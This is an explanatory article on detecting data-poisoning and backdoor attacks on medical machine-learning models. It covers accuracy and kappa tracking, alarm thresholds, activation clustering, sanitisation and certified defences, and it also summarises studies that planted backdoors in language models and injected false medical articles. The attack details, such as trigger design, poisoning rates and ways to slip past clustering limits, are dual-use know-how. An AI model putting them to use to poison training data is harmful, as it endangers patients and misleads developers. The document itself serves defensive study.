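Kappa separates the two. *Online Dictionary Learning Based Fault and Cyber Attack Detection for Power Systems* (2021), which uses it because some of the events it has to recognise are much rarer than others, gives the formula as

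kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the accuracy. Chance agreement is the accuracy the model would have if somebody shuffled its answers at random among the patients. A model that is always right has a kappa of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a kappa of 0.

The clean model gives the answer "ill" 950 times and "healthy" 9,050 times. After shuffling, 9.5% of the 500 ill patients would still get the answer "ill" and 90.5% of the 9,500 healthy patients would get "healthy". That makes about 8,645 correct answers, or 86.45%, so

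kappa = (0.95 − 0.8645) / (1 − 0.8645) = 0.63.

The poisoned model, with a sensitivity of 70%, predicts "ill" only 825 times. Its chance agreement is 87.6% and its kappa is 0.50. Accuracy has dropped by only 1.25 percentage points, while kappa has fallen by about a fifth. The program that always predicts "healthy" has a kappa of 0.

Kappa is still the better signal here, but its advantage is smaller than it looks, because kappa also varies more from one group of patients to the next. With 2,000 validation patients, chance alone typically moves kappa by about 0.034 and accuracy by about half a percentage point. The fall in kappa is therefore four times its usual variation, and the fall in accuracy is 2.6 times.

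Unlike accuracy, kappa also depends on the type of error. If the attack had caused 125 more false alarms instead of 125 more missed diagnoses, kappa would have dropped only to 0.57.

A reference value for kappa is valid only for a validation set with the same mix of patients. If half of the validation patients were ill, the same clean model would have a kappa of 0.90. A hospital that changes its validation set therefore has to test the last trusted model on the new set and record new reference values. Otherwise, it may mistake a change in kappa caused by the new set for an attack, or miss a real attack.

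### The size of the validation set

Even if nobody has touched the training data, a model's measured accuracy depends on which patients happen to be in the validation set. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a model with true accuracy p and a validation set of n patients, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 500 patients and a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about one percentage point. A clean model's measured accuracy would drop by 1.25 points or more by chance about one time in ten, so the hospital could not conclude much from a drop of that size. Halving the standard error requires four times as many patients. With 2,000 patients it is about half a point, and a clean model would show such a drop less than one time in a hundred.

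Testing the old and new models on the same patients helps because the hospital can compare their answers patient by patient. Suppose retraining on clean data normally makes 1% of the model's correct answers wrong and corrects about as many wrong ones. In a validation set of 500, that is about five patients each way. The attack makes roughly six more answers wrong, for a split of 11 to 5. Clean retraining would produce a split at least that uneven in the same direction about one time in ten, by chance. With 2,000 patients, the split would be about 45 to 20, and chance would produce one at least that uneven only about once in 700 tests.

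If a hospital tests the model on the same patients every month, and the set contains too few of the kind the attacker has chosen, repeating the test will not help. The hospital could replace some of the patients each year, provided it first tested the last trusted model on the new set.

### Sensitivity for each diagnosis

An attacker who wants the model to miss one disease does most of the damage among patients with that disease, so accuracy falls less across the whole validation set than it does for those patients. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, recommend examining the errors in each class as well as overall accuracy. They note that attackers who flip labels to target a single class do not aim for a large fall in accuracy.

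The next table shows how much this matters with 2,000 validation patients, 100 of them ill. The hospital raises an alarm when a metric falls two standard errors below its reference value. The last column gives the true sensitivity at which each metric would reach that limit on average.

| Metric | Reference value | Alarm limit | Sensitivity at which it reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
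| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.56 | 82% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 94.0% | 75.5% |

An attack that cut sensitivity to 80% would quadruple the number of missed diagnoses, but accuracy would usually stay within its limit. If the damage grew over several retrainings, sensitivity would normally trigger an alarm first, then kappa, then accuracy.

The difference is even larger with a small validation set. Among 500 patients, only about 25 would be ill. The clean model would miss one or two of them and the poisoned model seven or eight. An alarm triggered by five or more misses would detect the attack about 91% of the time, with a false alarm for a clean model less than 1% of the time. An alarm based on accuracy, with nearly the same false-alarm rate, would detect the attack only about 13% of the time.

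But with only 25 ill patients, each one counts for four percentage points of sensitivity, so the hospital could easily overlook a smaller attack, such as one that lowered sensitivity from 95% to 88%. Attacks are even harder to notice when the disease is rare. If a hospital's patients resembled those in the OpenML thyroid file, a random validation set of 500 would contain about 12 with the rarest diagnosis. To expect 100, the hospital would need a set of over 4,000, which is more than the whole file contains.

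The better solution is to choose validation patients by diagnosis instead of at random. A set of 250 ill and 250 healthy patients is no larger than before, but it reduces the standard error of sensitivity from 4.4 points to about 1.4. Even plain accuracy becomes useful, because the same attack would lower it from 95% to 82.5%. However, accuracy on this set is no longer the accuracy the hospital can expect among its ordinary patients.

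Choosing more ill patients for validation also leaves fewer for training, and a rare disease is already the easiest target for poisoning. If the hospital moved half of its 93 records of the rarest disease into the validation set, 47 well-placed false records could outnumber the 46 or so left for training. Asking other hospitals for confirmed cases might work better.

### Setting the threshold

The hospital has to define a sudden change numerically. It will often investigate clean models if it sets the limit close to the reference value, and it will let poisoned ones through if it sets the limit further away. The table shows this trade-off for accuracy in the example, with a random sample of 2,000 validation patients and a known clean accuracy of 95%.

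| Alarm if accuracy is below | False alarms per test of a clean model | Attacks missed per test |
|---|---|---|
| 94.5% | 15% | 8% |
| 94.0% | 2% | 32% |
| 93.5% | 0.1% | 68% |

With monthly testing, the first limit would cause about two false alarms a year and the second about one every four years. The first seems preferable if an investigation takes an afternoon and a missed attack could lead to deaths. But people who investigate repeated false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously, and then a low limit offers little protection.

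A hospital may also decide that some changes are too small to matter. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) deals with relevant deviations, its term for changes larger than a tolerance the user sets. In its tests, alarms became rarer as the tolerance grew, and in some cases almost stopped. For diagnosis, it would make sense to set the tolerance as a number of missed patients, since one point of accuracy can represent very different numbers of them.

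The standard error does not cover all the variation that occurs without poisoning, because retraining on slightly different records also changes the model. The hospital can measure this effect by rebuilding the model several times from trusted data, leaving out a different random selection of records each time. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) studied ways to monitor models that learn from unlabelled data. It set its thresholds in a similar way, at 1.1 times the largest value in separate control runs. This method did not guarantee a false-alarm rate, and the best metrics raised a timely alarm in only 9 of 26 cases. Those metrics did not use labels, so a hospital with confirmed diagnoses should have a better chance of a timely alarm.

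The number of control runs limits how low a false-alarm rate the hospital can set. If it rebuilds a clean model five times, the chance that a sixth clean model does worse than all five is one in six, or about 17%. Any threshold inside the range of those five results would cause more false alarms. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of monitors that predict when robots will fail, concludes that five calibration runs are not enough to set a 10% threshold. By the same reasoning, the hospital needs 19 clean rebuilds for a 5% false-alarm rate and 99 for 1%. This would be quick for a decision tree but slow for a large neural network.

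Testing many metrics repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A model with three thyroid diagnoses has a sensitivity and a specificity for each. Adding accuracy and kappa makes eight metrics, and testing them monthly makes 96 comparisons a year. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false alarm and all were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 62%. The real figure would be lower because the metrics overlap. For example, a missed diagnosis lowers sensitivity, accuracy and kappa together.

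To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at no more than 5%, the hospital could allow each comparison a false-alarm rate of 5% divided by 96, or about 0.05%. With 2,000 patients, accuracy would then have to fall by about 1.6 points to raise an alarm, and the hospital would miss the example's 1.25-point fall about three times in four. Sensitivity would raise an alarm at 14 missed diagnoses among 100 ill patients. The poisoned model misses about 30, so the hospital would still almost certainly catch it. It seems sensible to choose a few metrics in advance, starting with sensitivity for the diseases most dangerous to miss, and use the rest only to investigate an alarm.

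The hospital should also be careful about updating its reference values. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019) lowered its alarm threshold for one dataset after a new model went into use, because the signal it monitored had shifted to a new normal level. That is reasonable in ordinary monitoring, but here the new model may be poisoned. If the hospital resets the reference values after each retraining, they will include any loss of accuracy from the last attack, and the next test will treat that loss as normal.

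*Streaming Failure Forecasting* measured a related effect in a monitor that flags robot failures. When the monitor updated its threshold after every run, including failed ones, it had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% but flagged only 29.4% of failures. Updating only after successful runs raised the false-alarm rate to 8.2% and the share of failures flagged to 94.1%. A hospital can follow a similar rule by updating a reference value only after somebody has checked the new records and found nothing wrong.

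### What has to be trustworthy

The defence works only if the validation set is clean. If the model is tested on some of the newest records instead, an attacker who can add records can also corrupt the test. *Online Dictionary Learning Based Fault and Cyber Attack Detection for Power Systems* uses a similar method, testing the model on each incoming record before training on it. In the group from the earlier example, 40 records are labelled "ill" and 41 "healthy", so a poisoned model that always answers "healthy" gets 41 right, while a clean model that answers "ill" gets 40. On real patients of the same kind, the poisoned model is right 20% of the time and the clean model 80%.

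*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) found a similar problem with a different defence, which removes unusual records before training. This defence can be much weaker when it learns what is unusual from data the attacker may have poisoned. Keeping the validation set separate avoids this problem only if the people who can add training records cannot also change the validation set.

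The data must also be clean when the hospital records its reference values. If the attacker had already poisoned the data, the sensitivity of 70% would become the reference, and every later model would appear normal. Removing the false records might then trigger the first alarm, because the metrics would suddenly improve.

*Kairos* (2023), a system for detecting intruders in computer networks, depends on the same assumption, since it first learns from activity recorded when no attacker is present. The paper warns that later retraining may break the assumption and give attackers a chance to poison the model. A hospital could have doctors check the first training set against the original laboratory reports to make its starting point safer, but checking thousands of mammograms would take radiologists a lot of time.

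A passing test does not prove the training records are clean either. If 20 false records are already in the training set when the hospital tests the decision tree, the tree still classifies the group of 50 patients as ill and passes. The attacker then needs only 11 more false records to change that classification. A model can also pass with a backdoor in it, such as the one Joe and colleagues planted in models that predict patients' deaths.

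Finally, the diagnoses in the validation set must be correct. Random mistakes matter most for rare diseases. Suppose 5% of the labels in a set of 10,000 are wrong, and 500 patients are truly ill. About 475 healthy patients would then be labelled "ill", along with about 475 patients who really are ill. The clean model's measured sensitivity would be only 50%, because it correctly classifies most of those healthy patients as healthy. After the attack it would be 37.5%, a fall of 12.5 points, which is half the true fall of 25.

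The hospital can avoid most of this by confirming only the cases labelled "ill", which are relatively few. For thyroid disease, a repeat blood test would usually confirm or rule out the diagnosis. For cancer, the hospital might need a biopsy result or several years of follow-up, so the most reliable validation set may also be an old one, which is a problem if patients and equipment have since changed.

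### After an alarm

An alarm means the metrics have moved further than they usually would by chance. The hospital still does not know which records caused the change, or whether there was an attack. A laboratory may have started reporting TSH in a different unit, a clerk may have imported a file with the columns in the wrong order, or the patient population may have changed.

Better alarm messages may not solve this. The system in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* produced a report with each alarm, but overall the reports did not significantly help users identify the pattern behind the alarm. They helped more with one dataset than with the other, so they can sometimes be useful.

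The hospital should go back to the last trusted model while it investigates. To do this, it needs a copy of that model and its training records, stored where people who enter data cannot alter them. The older model will not have been trained on the newest patients' records, but a delay of a few weeks is unlikely to matter much for most diseases, so switching back does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false.

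Retraining automatically whenever accuracy falls would be a mistake. It can work when the models are merely out of date, but if false records caused the fall, new models trained on the same records will learn the same errors. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes software that checks its models' accuracy every day and, if accuracy falls below 90%, trains new models on the updated records and deploys them. The software measures accuracy on the collection of records it uses for retraining, so enough false labels could make a bad model appear to have recovered.

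The hospital can rule out some false alarms with a second validation set reserved for this purpose. With the 94.5% limit from the threshold table and 2,000 patients in each set, a clean model would fail both tests only about 2% of the time, compared with 15% for one test. The poisoned model would go undetected 16% of the time, up from 8%. Using two tests is still better than using a single test with a limit of 94.0%, which causes about as many false alarms but misses 32% of attacks.

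If the second test confirms the fall, staff can start with the records added since the last trusted model. If the hospital had 3,000 records and has since added 300, that leaves 300 to check instead of 3,300. They can narrow the search further by looking at which class's sensitivity fell. If the model has started to miss hypothyroidism, they can first take the new records that combine a high TSH with the diagnosis "normal" and compare them with the laboratory's own copies.

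Rebuilding the model from different sets of records can also help find the cause. The hospital could start with all the records and leave out one batch at a time. Suppose one batch contained 16 false records and another 15, and the tree's answer changed only when both were included. The tree would then recover when either batch was left out. Adding each new batch separately to the old records would miss the cause, because neither batch would change the answer alone. If the attacker had added many more false records than he needed, the hospital would have to leave out several batches together.

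The search should extend back past the date of the last successful test, since the attacker may have started earlier. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* uses the date of each record to measure how far in advance an attack began and how long it lasted, which the number of false records alone does not show. In the example with 20 false records before the last test and 11 after it, removing only the newest 11 would restore the tree's answers but leave the attacker with most of the false records he needs. Staff who find a false record should therefore check every other record from the same person or institution, including older ones. Dates are useful only if the attacker could not change them.

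Software that searches for poisoned records may not find them. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two such methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 10% of the training images poisoned. One found none of the poisoned images, and the other scored 0.545, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The methods might do better or worse on blood values with false diagnoses than on photographs with backdoors. But a hospital should not assume that an alarm was false just because the software found nothing.

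Another approach is to look at what the model has learned. *Using XAI Techniques to Detect Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks* tracks how strongly each attribute influences a model for hypothyroidism. If TSH suddenly had less influence, somebody might have added patients with high TSH and the diagnosis "normal". According to the study, the method requires some prior idea of what the attacker wants and can give both false positives and false negatives. After an alarm about one disease, the hospital already has that idea, so the method may be more useful for investigating an attack than for discovering it.

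Once staff have found false records, they can remove them or correct the diagnoses, then rebuild and retest the model. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* reports that flipping 15% of the labels reduced a neural network's accuracy to 39%, and that cleaning the labels using a trusted dataset brought it back to 91%. That attack was large and untargeted, and a few dozen false records aimed at one disease would probably be harder to find.

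If doctors have already used the poisoned model, its past answers also need checking, especially the all-clears. A thyroid clinic could search its laboratory database for patients the model cleared despite a high TSH and call them back within days. A breast-screening service can't run a similar search, and might need the last trusted model or a radiologist to reread all the cleared mammograms.

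## Which attacks does accuracy tracking miss, and what can catch them?

A validation set can only reveal errors on the kinds of patient it contains. If a fault affects a share s of the validation patients and lowers accuracy among them by d, overall accuracy falls by

s × d.

With a backdoor, the share of test records that the attack affects (s) is zero, because no ordinary record contains the trigger. With an attack on a small group, s is so small that the model can be wrong about everyone in the group and still pass the accuracy test.

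### Small groups of patients

Suppose one patient in 1,000 is both pregnant and hypothyroid, and an attacker makes the model classify all of these women as normal. The earlier validation set of 2,000 patients, 100 of them ill, would contain about two of them. The model would miss about seven ill patients instead of five, so sensitivity would fall from 95% to about 93%, still well above the alarm limit of 90.6%. Accuracy would fall by about 0.1 percentage points. About one random validation set in seven would contain no such patient, so the attack could not change any metric calculated from it.

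The attack also needs few false records. A training set of 3,000 would include about three of these women, so four false records could outnumber them, provided the learning algorithm treats these women as a separate group. A decision tree that requires at least 20 records in every final group could not separate them, but the same rule would stop it from learning anything genuine about such a small group.

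The hospital can add pregnant patients to the validation set, as it can with rare diagnoses, but it has to guess which groups an attacker might choose. Ten yes-or-no attributes, taken two at a time, define 180 groups, such as "pregnant and taking thyroxine". If the hospital tested them all, and the groups didn't overlap and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would get at least one false alarm in 84% of test rounds. It seems more practical to test the few groups in which a missed diagnosis would be most dangerous.

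### A backdoor made of missing values

Joe and colleagues planted their backdoor in models that predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. They used data from MIMIC-III, the database also used for the random label flips described earlier. Each record has cells for 17 measurements in each of a patient's first 48 hours, 816 in total. On average, 57% of the cells are empty because staff don't take every measurement every hour.

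Software fills each gap with the last measured value or, if there is none, with a standard one. It also gives the model a second table, called the mask, which marks each cell as measured or filled in. The mask improves predictions, perhaps because staff measure more often when they are worried about a patient, but an attacker can also hide a trigger in it.

The attacker chooses a pattern of measured and missing cells. He deletes or fills in values in some of the training records until each has that pattern, and reverses the recorded outcome, for example from "died" to "survived". The model learns to associate the pattern with survival. Later, the attacker imposes the same pattern on the record of a patient whose prediction he wants to change.

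A random pattern would look odd in an intensive care record, so the team trained a neural network on genuine masks to generate plausible ones. They then compared generated masks with genuine ones numerically, and 45% of these pairs were more alike than the median pair of genuine masks. The team did not test whether doctors could spot the altered records.

They poisoned 0%, 2% or 5% of the training records and trained four models: a linear one, a simple neural network and two neural networks designed for time series. They scored each model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients who die above patients who survive. A perfect model scores 1, while guessing scored 0.115 here because 11.5% of the test patients died.

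On records with the trigger, the score fell by as much as 0.45 and ended below what guessing would score. A poisoning rate of 2% did about as much damage as 5%, and a rate of only 0.4% was enough for the backdoor to work 98% of the time in the linear model. On ordinary records, the average fall was about 0.01, which a hospital would probably attribute to chance. The team also drew calibration curves, which compare the predicted risk of death with the share of patients who died. The curves of the poisoned and clean models differed by no more than 0.04.

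Scores on ordinary records dropped in only one case, when the attack disguised deaths as survivals in 5% of the training records. Deaths made up only 13.5% of those records, so the attacker had used up more than a third of the deaths and left the models with too few genuine examples. Accuracy tracking might have caught this version, but an attacker would have no reason to poison 5% of the records when 2% works as well.

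The hospital can't find the trigger by trying every pattern either, since 816 cells allow 2⁸¹⁶ of them. It could withhold the mask from the model, which should prevent this particular attack but would probably make the predictions a little worse.

Joe and colleagues also tried to restrict the backdoor to patients who weighed more than 80 kilograms. When they poisoned only those patients' records, the trigger worked on lighter patients too. To teach the models the difference, they had to add the trigger to some lighter patients' records while keeping the correct outcomes. These extra records made up 2.5% of the training data, so a more selective attack leaves more altered records for the hospital to find.

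The second stage may be the hardest in practice. To impose the pattern on a new patient, the attacker might have to change hundreds of cells in the patient's chart within two days of admission. Someone with that much access could probably mislead the doctors without a backdoor.

### Backdoors in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from huge collections of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

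Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, even though the documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

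This supports Abtahi and colleagues' argument that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, but only for backdoors, where there are no genuine examples of the trigger for the attacker to outnumber.

The result also held at a later stage of training. When Souly and colleagues trained a finished model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened during further training on clean text.

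The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic adds in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that attackers find it harder to get documents into the training data than to write them. A doctor would notice at once if a model produced gibberish. A model that recommended the wrong drug after a trigger would be more dangerous, and might be harder to create.

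### False medical articles

Another attack on language models needs no trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added false medical articles to The Pile, a large public collection of training text. A model trained on the altered collection might repeat the misinformation to anyone who asked about the topic.

NYU Langone, the hospital where the researchers work, mentions GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets, but the researchers poisoned their own, much smaller models, which had 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters. They then read hundreds of the models' answers and judged whether each could harm a patient.

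The lowest poisoning rate that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the training tokens. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8% at this rate, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. For the larger model, 0.001% is about a million tokens, or some 1,700 articles of the average length the team generated. At the team's costs, an attacker could produce these articles for less than four dollars, but would still have to get them into the training data.

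The benchmarks included MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical licensing exam questions. If ten of these concerned the poisoned topic and the model got all ten wrong instead of right, its score would fall by less than 0.8 percentage points. With this many questions, chance alone can easily move a score that much. The benchmarks also tested multiple-choice answers or predictions of a missing word, whereas the harmful statements appeared in free text. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that developers can't rely on benchmark performance as their main sign of safety. It also warns that malicious instructions hidden in documents a model retrieves are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

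Unlike someone poisoning a thyroid table, the attacker here needs no access to a hospital, because developers collect much of the text from public websites. He also doesn't have to choose a false diagnosis for each record, because the documents have no separate labels. The developer can't easily count false negatives and false positives, because one answer may contain nine true statements and one false one.

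But free text also helps defenders, because they can look up a general medical statement. Alber and colleagues built a check that does this automatically. GPT-4 breaks an answer into simple statements, each with two medical terms and the relationship between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". Another program finds the closest terms in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 such relationships extracted from medical papers. If the graph does not contain the relationship, the check flags the answer as possibly harmful.

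The check found 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Together with the reported accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 5% of a model's answers were harmful, about 8% of the flags would be correct, and doctors would soon learn to ignore the flags.

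Most of the check's errors seem to come from matching ordinary sentences to the graph. On statements taken directly from the graph or scrambled to make them false, the check scored 99.3% on a combined measure of precision and sensitivity. It scored 83.3% when people extracted the statements from real passages by hand, only slightly better than the 80.5% when GPT-4 extracted them. The check also wouldn't work against a poisoned thyroid model, because no database lists whether a new patient is ill.

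The team also tried simpler remedies, including telling the models to follow the best medical evidence, giving them relevant abstracts from published papers, and training them further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful answers. However, the models had not learned to follow instructions, so these remedies might work better on an assistant that has.

### Monitoring the attributes behind a diagnosis

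If a model learns from tables, a hospital can track each attribute's influence to raise alarms as well as investigate them. In *Using XAI Techniques to Detect Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks on Healthcare Applications*, Megdadi and Butt (2025) propose setting thresholds in advance for a few carefully chosen attributes, so that the system gives a warning if an attribute's influence crosses its threshold.

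A common way to measure influence is to shuffle the TSH values among patients and see how much the model's estimates change. This does not require the patients' true diagnoses, so the hospital could use thousands of recent records instead of a small validation set. It would still need to know that nobody had tampered with those records.

This kind of monitoring could also give an earlier warning than accuracy. In the example of 50 similar patients, 20 false records would lower the estimated chance of illness from 80% to 57% (40/70). The model would still classify these patients as ill, so accuracy and sensitivity would not change, but TSH would have visibly less influence on the estimate. With 11 more false records, the model would start to classify these patients as healthy.

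Attribute monitoring would probably miss a backdoor. It measures each attribute's influence across ordinary patients, whose records don't contain the trigger, and shuffling their values is very unlikely to create one. It could also miss an attack that affects only a small group. If TSH stopped mattering only for pregnant women, TSH's average influence over all patients would hardly fall. Developers also have to guess which attributes an attacker will affect, so attribute monitoring seems best as an addition to accuracy tracking for the most dangerous diagnoses.

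### Looking inside a neural network

To detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger, a defender needs some other trace of the poisoned records. In a neural network, that trace may be in the activations, the numbers its inner layers calculate for each input. A poisoned image and a clean one can get the same diagnosis but produce different activations.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested two methods that look for such differences. Both compare the activations of all training images with the same label.

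The spectral signature method finds the direction in which the activations vary most. If the poisoned images share a feature that the clean ones lack, they tend to lie far from the average in this direction, so the method gives higher scores to images that lie further out.

Activation clustering divides the images with each label into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect. It produces two clusters even when all the images are clean, so Tamang flagged the smaller cluster only if it contained at most 35% of the images with that label.

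The medical test used 4,708 small chest X-rays. Tamang added a white square to some of the pneumonia images and relabelled them as normal, so that the square would make the network classify an X-ray showing pneumonia as normal. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column is the chance that a poisoned image gets a higher spectral score than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

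| Images poisoned | Backdoor works | Accuracy on ordinary X-rays | Poisoned images found by clustering | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% | 86.6% | – | – |
| 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| 10% | 100% | 75.6% | 99.5% | 0.894 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, about 47 altered images were enough to plant a backdoor that almost always worked, and accuracy on ordinary X-rays did not fall. The drop in accuracy at 10% came largely from one run, in which accuracy was only 46.8%. Tamang could not explain that run, so we can't conclude that accuracy tracking reliably detects a backdoor at this rate.

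Clustering did very well here, with no false alarms on clean X-rays. The spectral scores are less useful than they look. In one run with 5% of the images poisoned, the 235 highest-scoring images included only 31% of the 235 poisoned ones, so staff who reviewed only those images would have missed most of the poisoned ones.

Both methods failed on the CIFAR-10 photographs at a poisoning rate of 10%. The 35% limit is a plausible reason for clustering's failure. Each of the ten classes made up 10% of the photographs, so the attack left half of the images with the target label poisoned. If the two clusters matched the clean and poisoned halves, neither would have been small enough to flag. Tamang found no explanation for the spectral method's failure.

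This suggests a weakness with rare diagnoses. In the OpenML thyroid file, an attacker who wanted false alarms for the rarest diagnosis could add a trigger to 51 records from other classes and relabel them. The poisoned records would then make up just over 35% of the 144 records with that label, so the same limit could hide them, even though the poisoning rate would be only 1.4%. An attacker who wants missed diagnoses uses the label "normal", which is usually the largest class, so the poisoned records should remain a small minority of that class.

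Clustering also flagged more than 1,400 clean photographs out of 50,000 in each of two runs, and none in the other three. A hospital could therefore get a false alarm just by retraining the same network.

The X-ray results come from one single-author preprint that used tiny images and a conspicuous trigger, a white square. An attacker could choose a less obvious one. Both methods require the training images and access to the network's inner layers, which a hospital that buys a commercial model may not have. Decision trees have no such layers, so a thyroid model built from them needs another defence.

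### Removing suspect records

Data sanitisation means removing suspect records before training. The simplest filters remove records that lie too far from the average for their label. These filters should work well against the thyroid attack, because a TSH of 40 is far above the average for patients labelled "normal".

However, the false records also change the mean and standard deviation. In the earlier example, eight false patients with a TSH of 40 raised the mean for "healthy" from 2 to 7.2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 13. A TSH of 40 is 38 standard deviations from the true mean but only 2.5 from the poisoned one, so a filter that removed values more than three standard deviations from the poisoned mean would keep all eight. The hospital can avoid this by calculating the limits from trusted records.

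A filter can also look for records that don't fit the model. Jagielski and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, called TRIM, for models that predict a number. According to Müller and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. The user estimates how many records are false.
2. TRIM trains a model on a random selection of the records, leaving out the estimated number.
3. It calculates the model's error on every record and keeps those with the smallest errors.
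4. It trains a new model on the records it kept, and repeats the last two steps until the result settles.

In the earlier dose example, ten false patients at the top of the range had a recorded dose of 0 and tilted the line for 100 genuine patients. The tilted line predicts a dose of about 0.57 for the false patients, so its error on each is about 0.57, while its largest error on any genuine patient is about 0.23. If the user tells TRIM to leave out ten records, it should therefore remove exactly the false ones, and the next line it fits will be correct.

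The user does not normally know how many records are false. If there are ten and he tells TRIM to leave out five, at least five remain. If he tells it to leave out 20, it also removes ten genuine patients' records, probably those with the most unusual doses. With warfarin, these could be the people for whom a standard dose is most dangerous. Müller and colleagues poisoned three datasets, including the warfarin data, at a rate of 4% and tried estimates of that rate from 0% to 10%. The results depended heavily on whether the estimate was right.

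Their own version, iTrim, repeats TRIM with different estimates and searches for the best one. They report that on 26 datasets it consistently did better than TRIM and effectively countered the attacks they considered, including StatP and their own attack, Flip. They also argue that a good defence should not spoil an unpoisoned dataset, because the user can't know in advance whether there has been an attack.

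The same approach can backfire with diagnoses. Once the attacker has added 31 false records to the group of 50, the model gives "healthy" a slightly higher probability than "ill", so its errors are larger on the 40 patients labelled "ill". A filter that removes the records with the largest errors would remove these genuine patients first and strengthen the attack. The filter can help only while the false records' label is still in the minority in the group.

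Later attacks have defeated common sanitisation filters, so a hospital should not assume that a dataset is clean because it has passed one.

### Rejecting records that do harm

A hospital can test each new record by training one model with it and one without it, then comparing their accuracy on the trusted validation set. If the record lowers accuracy, the hospital rejects it. The test does not depend on whether the record looks unusual, so it can catch an invented patient whose blood values are all ordinary.

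A single record rarely changes a model much, though. In the group of 50, accuracy tracking with a decision tree would accept the first 30 false records, because none of them changes any answer. It would reject the thirty-first, and the group would still get the right diagnosis. But it would also reject the record of the next genuine healthy patient in the group, which would have exactly the same effect.

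Testing records in batches makes their effect on accuracy easier to measure and takes less time. If the hospital tests everything from one clinic together, 31 false records in the batch would fail together. The hospital would then have to decide whether to reject the clinic's genuine records too. An attacker who spread the false records over several clinics could still get each batch accepted.

This defence relies on the same validation set as accuracy tracking, so it misses the same attacks. A record with a trigger does no measurable harm to ordinary patients, so the hospital would accept it.

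### Defences with a guarantee

The defences so far might fail against an attack their designers did not think of. A certified defence has a mathematical proof that it works if certain assumptions hold.

A voting method can protect a diagnosis from a limited number of false records. Suppose a hospital divides its 3,000 records among 100 models and diagnoses each patient by taking the models' most common answer. A fixed rule sends each record to exactly one model, so an added record can change at most one vote. If 80 models answer "ill" and 20 answer "healthy" before an attack, 29 false records can shift the vote to 51 to 49 at worst. The diagnosis is still "ill", whatever those records contain. The proof also covers backdoors, provided the models trained on clean data would have given the right answer on a record with the trigger.

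However, each model is trained on only about 30 patients. The rarest diagnosis in the thyroid file has 93 records, so many of the models would be trained without a single case of it. The combined vote on patients with that diagnosis would often be wrong or nearly tied, and a near tie provides almost no guarantee. This method therefore gives the least protection to the rare diagnoses that are easiest to attack.

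*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, the 2017 paper on filters, instead calculates an upper limit on the damage an attack can do after a filter has removed unusual records. A high limit is a useful warning. As Müller and colleagues point out, the paper itself reports that its two filters left the model vulnerable on a set of film reviews.

Another kind of proof concerns detection. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue that a trigger attack that works must change the data in a way that a statistical test can find. They observe that many poisoning attacks don't alter a model's performance in validation, so their test examines the data instead. The test assumes that the data source was once clean, which a hospital might be able to ensure by checking its first training set carefully.

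The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the proof shows only that the test does better than guessing. In experiments on photographs and road signs, the test did much better, with error rates close to those of the best existing methods. These experiments did not use medical data, and the proof applies only to attacks with triggers, so it does not cover an attack that adds a few dozen invented thyroid patients to the training data.

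No defence covers every attack. The table leaves out the voting method, which can limit the damage from any of the attacks on diagnoses but does not detect attacks.

| Attack | Can accuracy tracking detect it? | What else might detect it |
|---|---|---|
| False records for a whole diagnosis | Yes, with enough validation patients | Attribute monitoring, distance filters, rejecting harmful batches |
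| False records for a small group | Rarely | Extra validation patients from that group, distance filters |
| Backdoor in an image model | Usually not | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, tests for changed data |
| Backdoor in missing values | Usually not | Tests for changed data, though not yet tried on hospital records |
| False drug doses | Yes, if errors in the dose increase enough | TRIM, iTrim |
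| False articles in a language model's training text | No, if it relies on standard benchmarks | Knowledge-graph check, doctors who review the answers |

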